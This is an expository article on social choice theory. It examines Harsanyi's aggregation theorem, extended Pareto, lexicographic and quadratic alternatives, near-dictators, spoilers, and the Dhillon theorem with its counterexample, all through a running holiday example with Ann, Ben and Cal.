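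Someone who thinks states have a standing that other groups of citizens lack could reasonably reject extended Pareto. The condition allows a federation to give the residents of small states more weight than those of large ones. But each person must keep the same weight if the borders change, so the federation can't recalculate the weights to give each new state an equal say.

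## Which weaker assumptions let a group ignore some of its members?

A group ignores a member if that person's preferences never affect what the group prefers. Extended Pareto prevents this only when combined with other assumptions. Without the strict part of Extended Pareto, a group can ignore some members entirely. Without the continuity axiom, one member can take absolute priority over the others even when Extended Pareto holds in full. Without independence, every member can still affect the group's preferences, but a member's weight may depend on the options.

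### Ranked members

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal keep only the weak part of extended Pareto and let Ann decide whenever she is present. Any coalition that includes Ann then has her preference, and Ben and Cal as a pair average their utilities. This rule satisfies the weak part because when a coalition that includes Ann merges with another, the union keeps Ann's preference and so weakly prefers whatever both coalitions weakly prefer. But the rule violates the strict part. Ann is indifferent between the sea and no holiday, while Ben and Cal as a pair strictly prefer the sea. The strict part therefore requires all three together to strictly prefer the sea, but under this rule they are indifferent.

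Ann is a dictator here, meaning that the group follows her strict preferences whatever the others prefer. It ignores Ben and Cal completely.

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that, under certain conditions, every rule that satisfies the weak part ranks the members, with ties allowed, and gives each of them a positive weight. A coalition's utility is the weighted average of the utilities of its highest-ranked members, and the other members' utilities have no effect. If all members share one rank, this is the same formula as under extended Pareto. If they don't, the weights matter only relative to others in the same rank, so doubling all the weights in one rank changes nothing.

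The weak part would also allow a coalition to be indifferent between all lotteries. To rule this out, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi assume that every coalition, not just every member, strictly prefers the agreed better lottery to the agreed worse one.

The preferences of pairs show the ranking. Two people with different preferences share a rank if their point as a pair is strictly between their own points. If the pair's point is the same as one person's, that person ranks higher and overrules the other. Three people whose points form a triangle can't overrule one another in a circle. If Ann overruled Ben, Ben overruled Cal and Cal overruled Ann, the trio's point would have to lie on all three sides of the triangle, which is impossible. Lower-ranked members also can't gain influence by joining forces. If Ann overrules both Ben and Cal, the trio's point must lie on both the side from Ben to Ann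 and the side from Cal to Ann. These sides meet only at Ann's point, so that is the trio's point.

The theorem requires a condition called strong richness. For each member, there must be two others such that the three people's points form a triangle and, when the member pairs with either of them, the pair's point lies strictly between the two people's own points. Those two people therefore share the member's rank, so every rank contains at least three members. A group of five or fewer has only one rank, so strong richness and the weak part together give everyone a positive weight. A group of six can have two ranks. For example, Ann, Ben and Cal could invite three guests who have the same three preferences as they do. If every coalition that includes a host averages only its hosts' utilities, the rule ignores the guests in those coalitions but still satisfies strong richness.

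Ann's dictatorship over Ben and Cal fails strong richness, because every pair that includes Ann copies her preference. Her dictatorship still has the form that the theorem describes, but some other rules with a single person at the top do not. Without Ann in the group, Ben, Dan and Cal, whose points are on one line, could have inconsistent weights as pairs. Adding Ann made this impossible under extended Pareto, because her coalitions with the others fixed their weights. If all of these coalitions copy Ann's preference, they no longer fix the others' weights, and the inconsistency can return. The weak part of extended Pareto would still allow Ben to overrule Dan, Dan to overrule Cal and Cal to overrule Ben, with the three of them together adopting Dan's preference.

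### When similar members must count similarly

Ranks can also disappear if a rule must treat similar people similarly. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi consider rules for a range of possible members, described by numbers such as age. They call a rule continuous if replacing one member with a very similar one changes a coalition's preference only slightly. This differs from the continuity axiom, which concerns small changes in a lottery's probabilities.

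Suppose everyone aged 40 or over outranks everyone younger, and people of the same rank have equal weights. As a pair, a 60-year-old and someone just under 40 have the 60-year-old's preference. When the younger person turns 40, the pair's preference jumps to halfway between their individual preferences. Continuity rules out this jump, so under strong richness people of nearly the same age must have the same rank. If the set of possible members is convex, meaning that it includes everyone between any two of them, we can move from any member to any other in small steps. Rank never changes along the way, so everyone has the same rank and a positive weight.

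The theorem as printed assumes only richness, but it needs strong richness. Suppose there is one possible member for each age from 20 to 80, preferences change gradually with age, and the members' points lie along a curve. Suppose also that the oldest person in each coalition decides its preference. Replacing that person with someone slightly older or younger barely changes the coalition's preference, so the rule is continuous. The rule also satisfies richness and the weak part of extended Pareto, yet every coalition ignores all but its oldest member.

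### Priority orders

The strict part of extended Pareto doesn't exclude dictators by itself. Suppose Ann decides for the friends, Ben decides if she is indifferent, and Cal decides if both are indifferent. Smaller coalitions use the same order and skip anyone who isn't in them.

To check extended Pareto, suppose that two disjoint coalitions, A and B, both weakly prefer x to y. If all their members are indifferent, then A, B and their union are too. Otherwise, suppose the first member in the order who is not indifferent is in A. This person decides for both A and the union, because everyone earlier is indifferent. Since A weakly prefers x, this person must strictly prefer x, and so the union does too. The weak part therefore holds in either case. The strict part also holds, because if A or B strictly prefers x, someone is not indifferent, and the union then strictly prefers x.

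The group's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, so they violate only continuity. The group strictly prefers the sea to no holiday, because Ann is indifferent and Ben prefers the sea. But Ann prefers any chance of the longer trip, even one in a million, to the sea, so adding such a chance to "no holiday" reverses the group's preference. No real number can therefore be the group's utility for the sea. If no holiday has utility 0 and the longer trip has utility 1, the sea's utility would have to be greater than 0 but smaller than every positive probability of the longer trip.

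A list of numbers can represent these preferences. The list gives Ann's, Ben's and Cal's utilities in that order, so it is (0, 1, 0) for the sea and (0, 0, 0) for taking no holiday. The group compares the first numbers and moves on to the next ones only if there is a tie, much as a dictionary orders words. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) presents a theorem, proved by Hausner in 1954, that any ranking of lotteries that is complete and transitive and satisfies independence has such a representation, known as lexicographic expected utility. If continuity also holds, one number is enough.

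A similar form of Harsanyi's theorem still holds. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) show in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* that under strong Pareto the group's utility is still a sum of the members' utilities with positive weights, but the weights may no longer be ordinary numbers. For the three friends, the weights are the lists (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each is positive in dictionary order because its first non-zero entry is positive, but no multiple of Ben's weight is as large as Ann's. Continuity rules out this absolute priority by requiring the weights to be ordinary numbers, so that a large enough gain for Ben can always outweigh a small enough loss for Ann.

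In this priority order, the group doesn't ignore Ben or Cal, since both can break ties. It would ignore Dan if he came after Cal, because any lotteries that leave Ann, Ben and Cal indifferent are identical, so Dan would never have a tie to break. Extended Pareto required the group's preference to change when Dan joined under the continuity axiom, but without that axiom the four friends can have exactly the same preference as Ann, Ben and Cal and still satisfy both parts of extended Pareto.

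Giving up continuity doesn't always produce a dictator. Ann and Ben could add their utilities with equal weights and let Ann break ties, which corresponds to weights of (1, 1) for Ann and (1, 0) for Ben. McCarthy and colleagues also describe an infinite population in which everyone has the same infinitely small weight. One person's gain always counts in favour of an option there, but less than any fixed gain, however small, that everyone shares.

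For a group, a continuity axiom determines whether one member can take absolute priority over another. Epstein and Segal (1992) nevertheless call theirs "purely technical" in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, as it may appear to be for one person's preferences.

### Fair lotteries and independence

If a group finds two options equally good, independence requires it to find a coin toss between them just as good. If Ben and Cal have equal weights, the pair values the sea, the mountains and a coin toss between the two at 0.5 each.

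Peter Diamond objected to this implication in 1967. In his example, a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two people with equal claims. Under expected utility, giving it outright to the first person is as good as tossing a coin, but many people would consider the toss fairer because it gives both a chance. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of a seaman who had helped to evict passengers from an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the victims should have been chosen by lot.

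According to Mongin and Pivato, one argument in Harsanyi's 1975 reply was that social choices should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question of what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that the "great lottery of life" had already given everyone a chance before they were born, so there was no reason to hold another.

Epstein and Segal keep expected utility for individuals, along with strong Pareto and continuity for the group, but replace the group's independence axiom with two other requirements:

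- Mixture symmetry: if the group is indifferent between p and q, it is also indifferent between a lottery that gives p with probability 1/3 and q with probability 2/3, and one with these probabilities swapped. The same applies to any other pair of probabilities. This is weaker than independence.
- Randomization preference: if the group is indifferent between p and q, but one member strictly prefers p and another strictly prefers q, the group strictly prefers an even chance of p or q to either of them. This contradicts independence, which would make the group indifferent.

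They prove that the group's utility must then be a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities, so it can include squares and products of these utilities as well as the utilities themselves. The function increases whenever one member gains and nobody loses, so strong Pareto still holds.

For example, suppose each coalition scores a lottery by adding up 3u − u² for its members, where u is a member's expected utility on the common scale. For Ben and Cal, the sea and the mountains each score 2, and a coin toss between them scores 2.5. A lottery that gives one holiday a 75 per cent chance and the other 25 per cent scores 2.375, whichever holiday is more likely.

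This rule also satisfies both parts of extended Pareto. A union's score is the sum of the two coalitions' scores, so it can't fall if neither of theirs does, and it rises if one rises and the other doesn't fall. For a single person, 3u − u² increases with u as long as u is between 0 and 1, so individuals keep their own preferences. The rule therefore ignores nobody, but it doesn't give anyone a fixed weight. A small gain counts about three times as much for someone with utility 0 as for someone with utility 1. (Quadratic functions that multiply different members' utilities can violate extended Pareto, because the right trade-off between Ben and Cal may then depend on how well off Ann is.)

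Diamond's view faces a difficulty because the argument for tossing a coin seems to apply again after the toss. The loser could ask for another toss, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal respond that the group should remember the chance it has already given the loser. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Each person values health at 10, one unit of money at 2 and two units at 3. The group multiplies the two people's expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money, so each has an expected utility of 7 and the product is 49.

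Suppose the first person wins the toss. Following the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, whose product is 24. Giving both units of money to the second person would give 10 and 3, whose product is 30, so a group that forgot about the toss would break its own plan. If the group takes into account what would have happened had the second person won, its formula becomes

u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂

which gives 172 for the original plan and 156 for the alternative, so the group keeps to the plan. Epstein and Segal give a similar answer to Harsanyi's point about the lottery of life. If birth counts as the first toss, another one may not make things any fairer. They agree with Harsanyi, for instance, that randomly reallocating people's genes would be no better than leaving them as they are.

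Giving people equal chances also differs from giving them equal results. Mongin and Pivato discuss an example by Adler and Sanchirico in which one option gives two people utilities of 3 and 1 for certain, and another uses a coin toss to decide who gets 4 and who gets 0. A group that wants equal prospects would choose the coin toss, because each person's expected utility is 2, while a group that wants equal results would choose the first option, because it leaves a gap of 2 between the two people instead of 4. Diamond's objection therefore shows that independence conflicts with one idea of fairness, but that idea is open to dispute.

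### Small violations and weights near zero

A group might also satisfy the Pareto conditions only approximately. If the violations never exceed ε, then by Nascimento's stability theorem, some weighted sum of the members' utilities with no negative weights, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of the group's utility. The bound is ε/2 because the gap between the weighted sum and the group's utility varies by at most ε across lotteries, and the constant can centre that variation on zero.

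We can learn little from the theorem about members with small weights. Suppose the three friends as a group value the sea at 0.5 and the longer trip at 1, and allow violations of up to 0.06. Only Cal has a preference between the mountains and no holiday, so if the weighted sum were exact, the group's utility for the mountains would equal Cal's weight. In an approximate sum, Cal's weight can differ from that utility by up to 0.06, but it can't be negative.

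| Group's utility for the mountains | Possible weights for Cal |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0 to 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 to 0.06 |
| 0.03 | 0 to 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.26 |

The group in the first row goes against Cal's preference, the second ignores it, and the third gives it a little weight. Weights of 0 and 0.01 both fit all three groups, so a small positive weight in an approximate sum is not evidence that the group takes Cal into account. Cal's weight must be positive only in the last row, because the group's gain from the mountains there is more than 0.06.

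Nascimento gives a similar example in which a two-member group adopts the first member's preference and ignores the second's. This violates the exact strong Pareto condition. But for any ε above zero, the group satisfies the approximate version, and a sufficiently small positive weight for the second member fits. When there are finitely many outcomes, the approximate version guarantees that some set of positive weights fits. Stronger conditions are needed only in more general settings.

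The result also becomes less informative as ε grows. If ε is at least as large as the difference between the group's highest and lowest utilities, even a sum that gives everybody a weight of zero is close enough. In large groups, a much smaller ε is enough to let the group ignore one member. If 100 members each have a weight of 0.01 and utilities between 0 and 1, setting any one member's weight to zero changes the group's comparisons by at most 0.01.

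## What does a positive weight guarantee, and can one member still dominate?

A member with a positive weight decides for the group whenever the others, as a coalition, are indifferent. The weight guarantees nothing more if it can be arbitrarily small. One member can therefore come very close to being a dictator without violating extended Pareto.

### Breaking ties

Let w be one member's share of the group's total weight. When the group compares x with y, its gain from choosing x is

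w × (the member's gain) + (1 − w) × (the others' gain as a coalition)

If the others' gain is zero, only the first term remains, so the group gains exactly when the member does. The strict part of extended Pareto implies this directly, so the guarantee holds even without minimal agreement.

The others can be indifferent as a coalition even if none of them is indifferent individually. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have equal weights, and they compare a week by the sea with a coin toss between the longer trip and no holiday. Moving from the sea to the toss lowers Ben's utility by 0.5 and raises Cal's by 0.5, so as a pair they are indifferent. Ann's utility also rises by 0.5, so the group prefers the toss. If Ben had more weight than Cal, the pair would prefer the sea, and Ann's preference would no longer be enough to determine the group's.

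Under minimal agreement, this guarantee has two consequences. Let u be the member's common-scale utility, V the utility of the others as a coalition, and U the utility of the whole group. Since U = wu + (1 − w)V,

U − u = (1 − w)(V − u)

U − V = w(u − V)

Because w and 1 − w are both nonzero, the first equation implies that the group's preference matches one member's only if the others, as a coalition, share it. The second implies that dropping a member leaves the group's preference unchanged only if that member agreed with the others.

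The first consequence is that no member can be a dictator, unless there is nobody for them to overrule. If a group with a vN-M preference always follows Ann's strict preferences, it must share her indifferences too. Otherwise, mixing in small chances of a better and a worse lottery could turn one of her indifferences into a strict preference that the group didn't follow. The same argument shows that strict Pareto implies Pareto indifference.

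Under the second consequence, a member who makes no difference to one coalition can still make a difference to another. Dan values the sea and the mountains at 0.5 each. If Ben and Cal have equal weights, their preference as a pair is exactly the same as Dan's, so nothing changes when he joins them. But if Dan joins Ben alone, with equal weights, the value of the sea falls from 1 to 0.75.

### Near-dictators

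Suppose Ann has a weight of 0.98, and Ben and Cal have 0.01 each. If a change gives Ben a gain of 1 and leaves Cal indifferent, the group accepts it only if Ann loses less than 0.01/0.98, or about 0.0102. If Ben and Cal both gain 1, the limit is about 0.0204.

This group values a coin toss between the sea and the mountains at 0.01, so it prefers a 2 per cent chance of the longer trip and otherwise staying at home. Ben and Cal both prefer the toss, which they value at 0.5, to the small chance, which they value at 0.02, but Ann finds the toss worthless. The group overrules Ann only if the chance of the longer trip is below 1 per cent, so she loses very little when it does.

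When a group chooses from a short list, even these rare defeats may never occur. Suppose a committee chair assigns three candidates utilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and no other member's utilities for any two of them differ by more than 1. The chair's utilities for any two candidates differ by at least 0.3, so if the chair has 80 per cent of the weight, they contribute at least 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the group's comparison. The other members together can contribute at most 0.2 against this. The committee therefore ranks the candidates exactly as the chair does, whatever the others prefer.

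The same reasoning works for any finite menu that one member ranks strictly. Let d be the smallest difference in utility between two options for that member, and D the largest difference for the others as a coalition. The group's ranking matches the member's if the others' share of the weight is less than d/(d + D). This limit is above zero, so positive weights can always meet it. Someone who saw only the committee's choices among the candidates couldn't tell the committee from a dictatorship.

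The difference would show up in the group's preferences over lotteries, because mixing can shrink the chair's stake in a comparison without shrinking everyone else's. The two consequences rely on this. They concern the group's preferences over all lotteries, and they don't guarantee that anyone but the dominant member will ever get their way on the options the group actually faces.

A weight that dominates a small group may not dominate a large one. Suppose Ann's weight is 98 times that of anybody else. With 200 other members, she has about a third of the total weight. If each of the others gains 0.1, their combined gains outweigh a loss to Ann of up to about 0.2. Equal weights can also let a bloc come close to dictating the group's preference. If 98 people who share Ann's preferences form a group with Ben and Cal, and everyone has the same weight, the group's preference is the same as when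 Ann alone had 0.98.

The weights of members with identical preferences add up, and how the total is divided among them doesn't affect the group's preference. Each of them still has a positive weight, and losing one member slightly reduces their combined share of the weight.

### Indifferent members and direct opponents

Minimal agreement excludes anyone who is indifferent between all lotteries. Suppose such a person joins Ann. The two parts of extended Pareto then require the pair to adopt Ann's preference. The first consequence fails because the other person doesn't share that preference. The second fails because dropping the indifferent person would leave the group's preference unchanged. That person's weight could be any number, whether positive, zero or negative.

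Direct opponents cause more serious problems. Suppose Gus dislikes the sea exactly as much as Ben likes it, so that his utility is always the negative of Ben's. Since the strict part never applies to two people with opposite preferences, extended Pareto requires only that the pair be indifferent whenever both of them are. The pair's preference could be any of the following:

| Weights of Ben and Gus | Pair's utility | Pair's preference |
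|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2u − u = u | Same as Ben's |
| 1 and 1 | u − u = 0 | Indifferent between all lotteries |
| 1 and 2 | u − 2u = −u | Same as Gus's |

Here u is Ben's utility. In the first row, Gus has a positive weight, yet the group never follows his preference over Ben's. Gus would still decide if Ben were indifferent and Gus were not, but Ben is indifferent only when Gus is too.

With equal weights, Ben and Gus cancel each other out, so as a pair they are indifferent between all lotteries. If Ann joins them, the strict part of extended Pareto gives the trio exactly her preference, even if her weight is one in a million. Minimal agreement rules this out because it leaves no coalition indifferent between all lotteries.

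In a larger group, giving weight to someone's direct opponent works like giving that person a negative weight. If Ann, Ben, Cal and Gus all have a weight of 1, Gus cancels Ben, and the group values the sea no more than staying at home. If Gus's weight is 2, the group strictly prefers staying at home. Ben's weight is still positive, but the group now counts his liking for the sea as a reason to avoid it.

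### Spoilers and malice

Unlike Gus, who opposes only Ben, a spoiler opposes an entire group. Suppose Sam's utility is always the negative of the coalition utility of Ann, Ben and Cal. Once Sam joins, no change can benefit all four, because Sam loses whenever the three friends all gain.

The group can still have a preference when its members disagree, because the Pareto conditions leave the choice open. The three friends as a coalition are in the same position towards Sam as Ben is towards Gus, so the group can side with the friends, side with Sam or be indifferent. It sides with the friends if their total weight is greater than Sam's.

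In that case, giving Sam no weight would produce the same preference in the group of four. Extended Pareto still requires smaller coalitions to take Sam into account. If the friends have equal weights, they value the sea at 1/3 as a group, so Sam values it at −1/3. Ann is indifferent between the sea and no holiday, so she and Sam must prefer no holiday as a pair. They do so only because Sam opposes what the three friends want.

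A different kind of spoiler would oppose whatever the enlarged group finally decides, but could never win. Suppose the other members, as a coalition, strictly prefer x to y. If the enlarged group were indifferent, the spoiler would be too, and the strict part of extended Pareto would require the group to prefer x. If the group preferred y, the spoiler would prefer x, as the others do, and the group would again have to prefer x. Both cases are contradictory, so the group must prefer x.

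One response to spoilers is to exclude some preferences before adding up utilities. Harsanyi wanted social utility to leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our moral commitments to others rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another out of spite. Malicious people would still belong to the moral community, but their hostile preferences wouldn't count. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, describes perverse preferences as a continual embarrassment for utilitarianism, because utilities alone don't distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from that of indulging the person's sadism.

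The tie-breaking guarantee also applies to malicious preferences. Suppose one outcome includes a cruel joke at Cal's expense and a gift to Ben that exactly offsets it, so that the three friends as a coalition are indifferent between this outcome and one with neither. If a new member joins who enjoys cruelty and so prefers the outcome with the joke, the strict part requires the group of four to prefer it too.

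To avoid this, a group could replace people's actual preferences with versions free of malice. The theorem would apply to the new preferences if they still satisfied its assumptions. But removing malice raises a problem of scale. Suppose the agreed better lottery is worth 1 to Eve, and 0.6 of that comes from knowing that a neighbour she resents must stay at home. Without the resentment, it is worth only 0.4 to her. Returning her remaining utilities to the common scale would multiply them by 2.5, so at the same weight her harmless wishes would count for more than before. Leaving them unscaled would give her less weight on the common scale than she started with. Her preferences alone don't determine which option is right.

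It is also hard to say which preferences are antisocial. Someone who wants to win a race wants the other runners to lose, but may bear them no ill will. If we excluded every preference that objects to another person's preferences, we would have to exclude Harsanyi's objection to envy. If we excluded all concern with other people's lives, we would exclude generosity along with malice. There is a case for doing so, because if Cal cares about Ben's enjoyment, the group's utility counts that enjoyment twice, once through each of them. Harsanyi's reason for treating malice differently from generosity is a moral one, and extended Pareto supports neither side.

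### The size of a weight depends on the scale

Ann's weight of 0.98 looks like domination, but the number has no meaning apart from the scale of her utility. The group's utility can be written in two ways:

0.98 × Ann's + 0.01 × Ben's + 0.01 × Cal's

0.01 × (98 × Ann's) + 0.01 × Ben's + 0.01 × Cal's

If we multiply Ann's utilities by 98, they still represent her preferences, and now all three friends have equal weights. The group's ranking of lotteries stays the same. We can turn any set of positive weights into any other by rescaling the members' utilities in this way.

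Rescaling a member's utilities can't change the sign of their weight, because that would require multiplying the utilities by a negative number, which would reverse the member's preferences. The tie-breaking guarantee depends only on the sign, so it holds whatever scales we choose.

To decide whether Ann has too much influence, we need to compare how much the longer trip matters to each person. The group treats all three even-handedly if the trip matters 98 times as much to Ann as to Ben or Cal, but strongly favours Ann if it matters equally to all of them. We can't tell which is true from the common scale, because it doesn't compare one person with another.

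In his early work, Harsanyi accepted that different observers would compare people's utilities differently and so arrive at different weights. Mongin and Pivato recount that he later proposed choosing everyone's utility scale so that the weights are equal. They object that none of the theorem's assumptions justifies this choice, and they regret that he abandoned his earlier view.

### Is a weighted sum of utilities utilitarian?

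Utilitarianism is concerned with people's welfare, whereas vN-M utilities represent their choices between lotteries. This difference would remain even if we could compare people's utilities. The economist Amartya Sen objected on these grounds to Harsanyi's claim that his theorem supports utilitarianism, calling the theorem "primarily a representation theorem". That is, it describes the form a group's preferences must take, but does not show that the group maximises total welfare. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome calls this argument "the standard objection". Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi accept a similar limit on their own theorem, which they think is better understood as a representation of utilitarianism than as a justification of it.

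For example, suppose that two people are cautious about risks to their own welfare, and that each person's vN-M utility is the square root of their welfare. They have equal weights and two options:

| | Welfare | Total welfare | vN-M utilities | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Second option | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 |

A utilitarian would choose the first option, but the group chooses the second. The group's utility is a weighted sum with positive weights, as the theorem requires, yet the group gives up some total welfare for a more equal result.

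John Weymark developed the objection in a 1991 survey of the debate. He pointed out that representing preferences by expected utilities is only a convention. If we cube a person's expected utility for each lottery, the lotteries stay in the same order. With cubed numbers, the group's utility is no longer a weighted sum of its members' utilities, although nobody's preferences have changed. Weymark therefore concluded that the sum had no ethical significance.

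Harsanyi thought that vN-M utilities measure how much things matter to people. If someone risks their life to escape a country that denies them a university education, we can reasonably infer that they care a great deal about education. Harsanyi accused Sen of a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", in which a utilitarian adds up vN-M utilities to choose policies but refuses to call them welfare. Sen replied to such arguments that the utilities might be useful for predicting choices under risk without being the right numbers for discussing welfare.

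Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer the objection by defining utilitarianism independently, as Sen had suggested. They start with an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They assume that each person's welfare and vN-M utility put these outcomes in the same order, but not that the differences between outcomes match in size. Their central assumption is that the observer could extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies the vN-M axioms and Pareto indifference.

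By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of people's vN-M utilities then represents the extended ranking. For outcomes without risk, this sum must give the same order as total welfare, so it can depend only on the total. Suppose Ben's welfare rises by one unit. The effect on the sum can depend only on what the total was before. But the effect is the same however well off Cal is, and the total is higher when Cal is better off. The effect must therefore be the same at every total, so Ben's vN-M utility rises in proportion to his welfare. The same holds for everyone else.

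An observer who cares only about total welfare is indifferent between giving the two cautious people welfare of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each. Indifference between the first two options requires equal weights on their vN-M utilities. But with weights of 1, the utilities sum to 1 in the first two options and about 1.41 in the third. No weighted sum can produce the observer's ranking, so the ranking can't be extended to lotteries in the way that Fleurbaey and Mongin assume.

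Any observer whose preferences satisfy the vN-M axioms and strong Pareto must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's welfare, with positive weights. This follows from applying Harsanyi's theorem again, once each person's welfare has been shown to be a vN-M utility. The proof also requires that people's welfare can vary continuously and independently. That is plausible for private goods, but may fail if everyone shares the same public goods and has similar tastes.

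Someone who thinks that welfare and vN-M utility differ could reject the central assumption. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that Harsanyi could not consistently reject it, because he required every social observer to satisfy the same conditions, and that they know of no other utilitarian who would reject it. They take more seriously the option of rejecting the vN-M axioms or the Pareto condition, as Diamond's coin-toss example might lead us to do. Their argument therefore works against someone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions but denies that they have anything to do with utilitarianism, though it gives no reason to accept those conditions.

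Greaves offers a different defence of Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that before decision theory existed, words such as "well-being" probably didn't determine exactly how much better one outcome was than another. If so, Harsanyi used vN-M utility to make a vague idea precise, and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on that understanding. He didn't confuse vN-M utility with an existing measure of welfare. But critics could make the idea precise in another way, and for the two cautious people, a different measure could reverse the ranking of the options.

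Weymark also revised his position in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005). He grants that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse identified, though he does not think their proposal settles the normative question. The vN-M axioms don't show that utility measures welfare, but Mongin and Pivato point out that this doesn't mean utility fails to measure it, a distinction that critics of Harsanyi sometimes miss. Additional axioms could establish the connection, and each set needs to be judged on its merits.

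Even if vN-M utilities measure welfare, the theorem supports only weighted utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians such as Bentham counted everyone's welfare equally, and Greaves agrees with the critics that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish equal weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that unequal weights are a weakness for a utilitarian. A group that counts Ann's welfare 98 times as much as Ben's or Cal's is still weighted utilitarian and still satisfies extended Pareto.

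## Can the weights stay fixed when members' preferences change?

A committee usually adopts its rule before it knows its members' preferences, which can also change later. A social welfare function gives the group a preference for every possible profile of members' preferences. Under extended Pareto, a change in one member's preferences can change that member's own weight, but not the ratio between any two other members' weights.

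### Harsanyi's theorem across profiles

If the group satisfies strong Pareto in every profile, Harsanyi's theorem provides positive weights for each profile. The theorem doesn't link the weights in one profile to those in another, so a member's weight can depend on everyone's preferences. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give two examples. A paternalistic rule could give almost no weight to anyone who shows "bad taste" by ranking a particular option above another. A rule that protects minorities could give extra weight to people whose preferences are unusual.

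Extended Pareto rules out the second kind of rule, provided that a coalition's preference depends only on its own members' preferences. Suppose a rule gives Ann, Ben and Cal a weight of 1 each, but doubles the weight of anyone who is alone in preferring one of the two short holidays to the other. Only Ben prefers the sea and only Cal prefers the mountains, so each has a weight of 2, while Ann, who is indifferent, keeps a weight of 1. Ann and Ben's point as a pair is then (2/3, 0). Now suppose Cal comes to value the sea at 1 and the mountains at 0.5. Ben is no longer alone, so his weight falls to 1, which would move the pair to (1/2, 0). But the pair's preference must stay the same, because neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind.

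The paternalistic rule passes this test. If the group halves the weight of anyone who prefers the sea to the mountains, Cal's weight halves when Cal switches to preferring the sea, but the ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's doesn't change.

The restriction applies only to groups of three or more. In a group of two, the ratio of their weights can depend in any way on both members' preferences, because the pair is the whole group.

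### Dhillon's theorem

Dhillon was the first to study extended Pareto across profiles. Her version of the axiom applies only when the whole society is split into two groups. Each group has a rule that turns its members' preferences into a group preference, and both parts of extended Pareto apply to these two preferences. She also assumes that if every member of a group is indifferent between everything, so is the group.

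Her main theorem states that society's utility is then

U(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + vₙ(x)

where v₁ is a utility function that represents the first member's preference and depends on nothing else, and similarly for the others. For each preference that a member might have, the rule therefore picks one utility function in advance, and society adds up whichever functions apply. The theorem requires at least four members, four outcomes, and three members whose utilities are linearly independent. Dhillon notes in the 1995 version that a weighted sum whose weights depend on the whole profile violates the axiom.

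The proof has four main steps.

1. If everyone outside a group is indifferent between everything, society must adopt the group's preference. Dhillon uses this to show that smaller groups satisfy extended Pareto too, by treating each of them as a society in which everybody else is indifferent.
2. Harsanyi's theorem applies with groups in place of individuals. The utility of a union is therefore a sum of the groups' utilities with positive weights.
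3. For three members with independent utilities, the ratio of any two members' weights is the same in the trio as in the pair. The pair's preference depends only on its two members, so the ratio does too. As in the case of a single profile, the three ratios multiply to 1.
4. Dhillon extends the result to larger groups, and to groups whose members' utilities are not independent, by adding and removing members.

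The third step separates one person's weight from another's. We can set Ann's weight at 1 for her present preference. If Ben's weight relative to hers is 2 with one preference and 5 with another, and Cal's is 3, then Cal's weight relative to Ben's must be 3/2 in the first case and 3/5 in the second. Comparisons with Ann therefore determine a weight for every preference that Ben or Cal might have.

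### The counterexample

The theorem is false as stated. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, give a rule that satisfies the axiom but doesn't have the form the theorem requires. They took the theorem to cover only profiles with at least three linearly independent utilities, and Dhillon confirmed to them that this was the intended reading.

This limit on the profiles undermines the first step of the proof. To treat Ann and Ben as a society of their own, we have to suppose that everyone else is indifferent between all lotteries. That leaves at most two independent utilities, so the theorem doesn't cover the profile, and the pair might not satisfy even the ordinary Pareto condition.

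A rule for Ann, Ben, Cal and Eve shows how much can go wrong. Each coalition adds up its members' utilities, each scaled from 0 for that member's worst outcome to 1 for the best, and then adds a bonus to the option of no holiday.

| Size of coalition | Bonus for no holiday |
|---|---|
| One person | 0 |
| Two people | 5 |
| Three people | 10 |
| All four | 10 |

The only exception is a coalition whose members are all indifferent between everything, which is indifferent too. However we split the four friends into two groups, the groups' bonuses add up to 10, so the utility of all four together is the sum of the two groups' utilities. The rule therefore satisfies both parts of Dhillon's axiom. Yet each of the four friends prefers the longer trip to no holiday, while the four together value the trip at 4 and no holiday at 10.

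If the rule had to cover every profile, it would contradict itself. If Ann and Ben became indifferent between everything and we split the friends into pairs, the group would have the same preference as Cal and Eve, which includes a bonus of 5. If we instead split off Ann alone, the group would have the same preference as the other three, which includes a bonus of 10. This contradiction doesn't appear when the profiles are limited.

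So when the axiom covers only splits of the whole group, the failure can leave members without positive weights, as well as making the weights depend on other people's preferences. The version of extended Pareto that covers all disjoint coalitions excludes the bonus rule. Ann and Ben both prefer the longer trip to no holiday, so the pair must too, but the rule gives the pair a utility of 2 for the trip and 5 for no holiday. Under this version, positive weights follow within each profile without Dhillon's theorem.

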